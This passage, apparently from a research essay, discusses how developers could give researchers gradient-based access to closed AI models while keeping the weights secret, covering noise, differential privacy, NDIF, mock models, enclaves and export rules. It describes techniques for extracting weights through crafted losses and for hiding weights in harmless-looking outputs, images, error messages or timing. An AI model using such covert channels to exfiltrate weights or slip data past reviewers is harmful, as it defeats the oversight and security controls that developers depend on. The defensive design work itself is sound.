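The user may not need to repeat requests to overcome the noise. As with the squared norm, scaling up the loss makes the noise negligible unless the provider clips the gradient, for example to a maximum norm of 1. Even with clipping, if the loss code can read weights as plain numbers, the user can make the norm 1 when a particular bit of a weight is 1, and 0 otherwise. Noise of 0.1 rarely hides that difference, so 16 requests, one for each bit, usually disclose a 16-bit weight.

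Noise and clipping together reduce how much information each answer can carry. For answers between 0 and 1 with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Shannon's formula for noisy channels gives a limit of about 2.35 bits per answer, compared with 32 bits for an exact answer. A provider could therefore offer about 14 times as many answers within the same information budget, but it would still need to limit the total.

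The provider could instead save each noisy answer and return it whenever the same request is repeated, so averaging identical requests would not reduce the noise. But a user who is allowed to write any loss can change c from 0.5 to 0.501 and get fresh noise on the same weight. Saved answers work better with a short menu of losses and a fixed set of examples, because the server can then detect repeated requests.

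Experiments on small models show that attackers can reduce noise by averaging. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack on logistic regression models that return noisy predictions. The attacker repeats each query, averages the replies and solves the resulting equations. Across three datasets, the copies' similarity to the original rose from 61–67% with 1,000 queries to 88% with 20,000. The replies were predictions, not gradient summaries, but averaging reduces independent noise in both.

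### Can differential privacy protect weights?

Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise to add. A procedure is differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, sometimes with a small extra allowance. A smaller ε means more privacy. The ε values of separate answers add up, so 100 answers with ε = 0.01 each have a combined ε of at most 1.

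The records are normally training examples, so the guarantee protects the people in the data, not the model. A developer could train a model with differential privacy and still disclose every weight by returning the squared-norm gradient. Abdelghafar and colleagues also treat the data as the secret. They derive a limit, in bits, on how much published weights can reveal about whether an example was in the training set.

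Some researchers have tried to keep the model itself secret. *Information Laundering for Model Privacy* (2020) called finding principled ways to do this an open problem, and *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) distinguishes protecting a trained model from protecting individuals' data. A survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), lists three papers that use differential privacy against model copying. In two of them, Zheng and colleagues add noise to a classifier's answers near its decision boundary and save the answers to reuse if a query is repeated.

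Yan, Li and colleagues tested that method with ε = 1 in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020). Under the method's formula, the classifier gives the true label near the boundary 84% of the time, so a majority vote over 25 independent repeats is almost always right. The copies stayed more than 80% similar to the originals on every dataset. According to the survey, this attack succeeds only when the service doesn't save its answers. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places generally protected the models even less.

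Yan and colleagues estimate how much a user has learned and add more noise as the estimate rises. This kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, though they acknowledge that it slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The defense also depends on a good estimate. An older monitoring method, set to raise an alarm when a user had extracted 60% of a spam filter, raised it only at about 90%. Counting exported bits doesn't require estimating how much the user has learned.

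A short search found no work that applies differential privacy to the weights behind a gradient interface. Differential privacy usually makes it hard to tell apart two datasets that differ in one record, so applying it here would require choosing which pairs of models should be hard to tell apart. If the pairs differ in a single weight, the guarantee hides each weight separately, but the user can still learn about patterns across many weights. If the guarantee covers any two models, the replies must be almost the same for every model, so researchers learn almost nothing from them.

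### Which questions can researchers still answer?

Researchers who receive only scores can still ask which training examples resemble a harmful answer, which ones to remove, and whether two datasets push a model in the same direction. They can also use influence functions if the server computes the curvature and they know what the examples are. LoRIF's introduction lists debugging, safety auditing and diagnosing contaminated or poisoned data among the uses of such methods.

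Researchers who receive only summaries can't find out which parameters produce a behaviour. v accounts for 92% of the inner product of 58.5, but a researcher who receives only the total can't see that. Separate inner products for each layer, 1.5 and 57, would show that most of the total comes from the second layer, but not that it comes from v, and one layer of a large model can contain hundreds of millions of weights. To edit particular weights or split them into components, researchers need the detail that the summary removes.

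Researchers also depend on the provider's choice of summary. Reddy and colleagues used the last four blocks of the network after comparing several options on a maths dataset. With two blocks, their measure of how well gradients predicted newly solved problems fell from 0.684 to 0.65. Someone who receives only finished scores can't run that comparison unless the provider offers the number of blocks as a setting.

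## Can researchers use gradients that never leave the developer's servers?

Reddy and colleagues compared several sets of layers before choosing the ones for their gradient scores. A researcher who receives only finished scores can't make that comparison. But the developer could run the researcher's code on the servers that hold the weights and release only the result. The code could use any gradient, including the gradient of the squared norm, and the weights would stay secret as long as the result didn't contain them.

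### Training a model, then questioning it

In the simplest version, a training service, the server computes the gradient, applies it as a training step, and lets the researcher query the changed model. In the three-parameter model from the introduction, one step on the squared-error loss with a step size of 0.01 lowered the output for the input 2 from 4 to 3.24. The researcher can see that change without seeing the gradient, (2, 12, 2). Researchers could run the fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' study with only this kind of access.

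The researcher could even use half the squared norm of the weights as the loss. Its gradient equals the weights, (3, 0.5, 1), so the step multiplies every weight by 0.99 and the output becomes 3.93. Someone studying weight decay would get a useful measurement, and the gradient would stay on the server.

Exact outputs can still disclose weights slowly. If the loss is a weight v, a training step lowers v from 0.5 to 0.49 and the output from 4 to 3.94. If the loss is ½v², the same step lowers v to 0.495 and the output to 3.97. The researcher sees the output drop half as much with the second loss and can infer that v is 0.5. Sampled text is less precise, but a loss computed from the weights could train the model to include them in its answers. The developer can prevent both kinds of disclosure by accepting only losses on the model's outputs, as Tinker does. Alternatively, it could allow other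 losses but limit how many answers the researcher gets from the resulting model.

The changed model needs protection too. In the report of RUSI's task force on secure access, Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone could tamper with its behaviour for every later user. They list sandboxed fine-tuning as one control. A developer could give each researcher a separate copy or adapter that nobody else can reach, and delete it afterwards.

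### Running the analysis remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already works this way. It returns only the values that a researcher's code marks for saving, so a program can compute a gradient with billions of entries and save a single number. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the NNsight software connects the researcher's operations to the model through "getters", which copy a value out of the model's computation, and "setters", which put a changed value back.

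Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues chose this arrangement largely for speed. They compared NDIF with Petals, a network of shared computers that sends a model's internal values to users, who edit them and send them back. NDIF was much faster for experiments of this kind because it edits the values on the server and can calculate the final measurement there too. Remote execution added a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size, and for models with 3 billion parameters or more it was faster than researchers running the experiment on their own computing cluster.

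The weights on NDIF aren't secret. NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, all open for public use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list parameters among the things NNsight can access, but they explain that the shared NDIF server blocks direct access to them and accepts only approved operations. These limits are meant to stop researchers who share one copy of a model from interfering with each other. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so it has to give each user a separate copy.

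Blocking direct access to a closed model's weights wouldn't be enough to hide them. As in the two-layer example, a user who sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) into a layer and saves the outputs gets the columns of its weight matrix, without needing a gradient. With setters this works at any depth, because a setter replaces the layer's usual input.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, David Bau (2024), suggested a different protection for closed models, which combines contracts that forbid copying the weights with a limit on how much data leaves the service. The limit should be so low that copying the model would take many months or years even with the combined bandwidth of all users, and a vigilant provider would notice the attempt.

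Suppose the provider of a 140-gigabyte model wants copying to take at least a year. All users together can then download about 384 megabytes a day. With 1,000 users, each gets 384 kilobytes, which is enough for about 96,000 scores at 32 bits each, but only 23 activation vectors of length 8,192 at 16 bits per entry. Bau expected researchers to do the full range of legitimate work with minimal downloads. That seems right for people who want scores, but less so for interpretability researchers who explore raw activations. The limit grows with the size of the model, so a model with a trillion parameters would allow about 14 times as much.

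Bau's memo describes a plan rather than a working service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues likewise thought companies could technically support their design while keeping parameters secret, but acknowledged that the design didn't provide access to proprietary models.

### Testing code on a mock model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, proposed that researchers who can't see the real model write and test their code on a mock. As Bucknall and Trager describe the proposal, auditors write their code with fake pieces of the AI system and of third-party datasets, then apply it remotely to the real system. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that OpenMined's scheme requires the model's owner to view and approve all the audit code.

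A mock can show whether code runs, but not whether its results make sense. Suppose the developer publishes a mock of the three-parameter model with the weights (1, 1, 0). A researcher wants the cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples, the input 2 with right answer 2 and the input 1 with right answer 1. The mock gets both answers right, so both gradients are zero and the code fails when it divides by their norms. On the real model the same code gives 0.988. Code that works on the mock can also fail on the real model, if the real model produces numbers too large for the number format. A small open model with the same interface would be a more realistic test than random weights.

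As a simpler check, NNsight can work out the shape and number format of each value on the researcher's computer, without calculating the value. This catches many mistakes before the job reaches the server.

Both methods normally reveal the sizes of the model's layers. A developer who wants to hide them could supply a mock with different sizes and require code that works with any size, though this would make some experiments harder to write.

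### Working inside an enclave

With a mock, the researcher has to trust the developer to run the approved code correctly and not misuse it. An enclave can reduce the need for trust on both sides. A session might work like this:

1. Both sides use attestation to check which software the enclave is running.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the researcher sends in encrypted code and test data.
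3. The enclave decrypts them, runs the code and computes any gradients it needs.
4. An export rule checks the result. The enclave releases what passes and deletes the rest.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration of an enclave by OpenMined, in which the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. The demonstration was limited to benchmark tests. Computing gradients takes more memory and time than answering test questions, so the demonstration doesn't show that gradient research would be practical in an enclave.

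| System | Gradients | What may leave | Secret weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDIF | Supported | Any value the code marks for saving | No |
| Bau's plan for closed models | Supported | Saved values, up to a bandwidth limit | Yes |
| OpenMined's mock-model proposal | Depend on which code the owner approves | Results of approved code | Yes |
| OpenMined's enclave demonstration | Outside its scope | Benchmark results | Yes, but not the architecture |

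### What should the export rule allow?

Code that can read the weights can also put them in its result. A researcher might ask to export a "sensitivity score" of 0.8 that is really the model's first weight. A reviewer can't tell by looking at the number, and the code could scramble the weight to hide it further. The export rule therefore has to limit both the size and the type of each result, counting bits in the same way as a budget for gradient summaries.

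The type matters because some harmless-looking results have room for a lot of weights:

| Result | Most it can carry | Equivalent in 16-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes or no | 1 bit | One sixteenth |
| A score from 0.00 to 1.00 | 6.7 bits | Less than half |
| A ranking of 100 known examples | 525 bits | 32 |
| 3,000 characters of text, with 64 possible characters | 18,000 bits | 1,125 |
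| A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 24 million bits | 1.5 million |

Heat maps of gradients are common in interpretability papers, but an image file could hide 1.5 million weights in small variations of colour. The developer can instead export a short list of rounded numbers and let the researcher draw the heat map outside the server. Similarly, if a researcher needs to know which 100 examples scored highest but not their order, the server can sort the names alphabetically so that the order can't be used to hide weights.

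Error messages also need a fixed form, because code can raise an error that contains a weight. The server could return only a line number and an error code from a short list, and both would still count towards the budget. Releasing results at set times would stop code from signalling weights through its running time.

Human reviewers are still useful for judging whether a result answers the stated question and how much precision it needs. For example, a researcher who wants to remove the worst 20% of training examples doesn't need a 32-bit score for each one. But security shouldn't depend on reviewers detecting weights hidden in the results, because a careful attacker can make them undetectable.

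### Researchers have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator as well as the developer. They describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side requires information that the other wants to keep private. The developer may want to hide its weights, architecture and training methods, while the evaluator may want to hide its test questions and methods.

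The evaluator has several reasons to keep its tests and methods from the developer. Test questions become less useful if they end up in training data, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous to share. A developer who knows how the evaluator measures success can also improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier judged only on how many true cases it catches, which can score higher by flagging more cases overall. Gradient research can be especially revealing, because the loss and the prompts show which behaviour the researcher suspects.

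Existing arrangements offer little protection against this. A developer that runs the API can in principle record everything evaluators send, and evaluators may have no way to verify a promise not to keep the data. For this reason, the ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than the fully private one. Evaluators also have little bargaining power because they depend on voluntary agreements that a developer can refuse.

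Bucknall and colleagues suggest three directions for further work: neutral intermediaries, cryptography and enclaves. A neutral intermediary could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Bau also proposed neutral hosts for NDIF, partly because companies that build applications don't want to give their training data to a model developer that might compete with them. Cryptography might one day prove that a developer isn't logging an evaluator's requests, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work aimed at this.

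An export limit fits well with mutual privacy, because the bits that leave an enclave can be counted without anyone reading the researcher's code. OpenMined's mock-model scheme, by contrast, requires someone to read and approve the code. However, an export limit protects only the weights. A developer might also want to know that an evaluator is keeping to the agreed purpose, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that this may require some view of the evaluator's work.

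Bucknall and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that evaluations should be open so that the public can judge their quality. They find this persuasive, but think an accreditation scheme could provide some of the same trust, with more openness for less sensitive tests. The second is that developers can help evaluators if they know what the evaluators are doing. After an audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows.

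### What does the RUSI task force recommend?

Hurel and colleagues concentrate on the developer's risks. They rate read access to a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. To guard against theft, they recommend enclaves, environments that don't allow exports, access limited to a specific evaluation, and logs of each session for later review. Developers are responsible for the technical controls, and both sides share responsibility for most of the procedures and contracts.

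They also want evaluators to request only the access they need, and developers to build environments that make it technically difficult to extract more. To show the danger of sending out copies, they cite LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The recommendations leave the details of a gradient service open. Hurel and colleagues include gradients in their definition of white-box access, but their risk analysis mentions only activations and weights as examples of readable internals. They don't specify what researchers may take out of a no-export environment, although researchers need to take out some findings. They deliberately avoid defining "sufficient access", and describe their risk ratings as indicative and in need of evidence from real evaluations.

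Session logs are also hard to reconcile with Bucknall and colleagues' argument, because a developer who reviews complete logs will see the evaluator's test prompts. A neutral intermediary could hold the logs and report only breaches of the agreement, but the two sides would again have to find someone they both trust.

### What do researchers lose?

The main drawback is slower exploration. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to try next. If a person takes a day to review each export, an evaluator gets at most 20 rounds in the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate. Automatic approval of small results of a fixed type could avoid most of the delay, and people would review only the larger results.

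Debugging is harder too. When code fails on the real model but works on the mock, the researcher has to find the problem from an error code. The developer's staff could look at the full error and help, but they would then see the researcher's code. Researchers could also include tests that return only yes or no, such as a check for invalid numbers in the gradients.

Reviewers need time and expertise, and a developer's own staff may be reluctant to approve research that could embarrass the company. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board independent of the company's research could decide which projects get access, with more sensitive access for researchers who have earned more trust. They conceded that choosing the criteria fairly would be difficult. Letting other researchers reuse code that has already been reviewed would save time. For example, an approved program for influence functions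 could run on new examples without another code review, provided the export limit still applied.

The most serious objection is that outsiders can't fully check the results, though they can check some of them for consistency. For example, a researcher with the inner product of two gradients could ask the server to take a training step on one example and measure whether the loss on the other falls by about the predicted amount. Agreement would be good evidence that the code works, but not that the server used the right model.

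Bucknall and colleagues worry that a developer could evaluate one version and release another. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about the model, and think cryptography could eventually prove that the evaluated and released versions match. An enclave could help by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it used, but the public service would also have to provide a fingerprint that outsiders can verify. Even then, another researcher would need the developer's permission to repeat the experiment.
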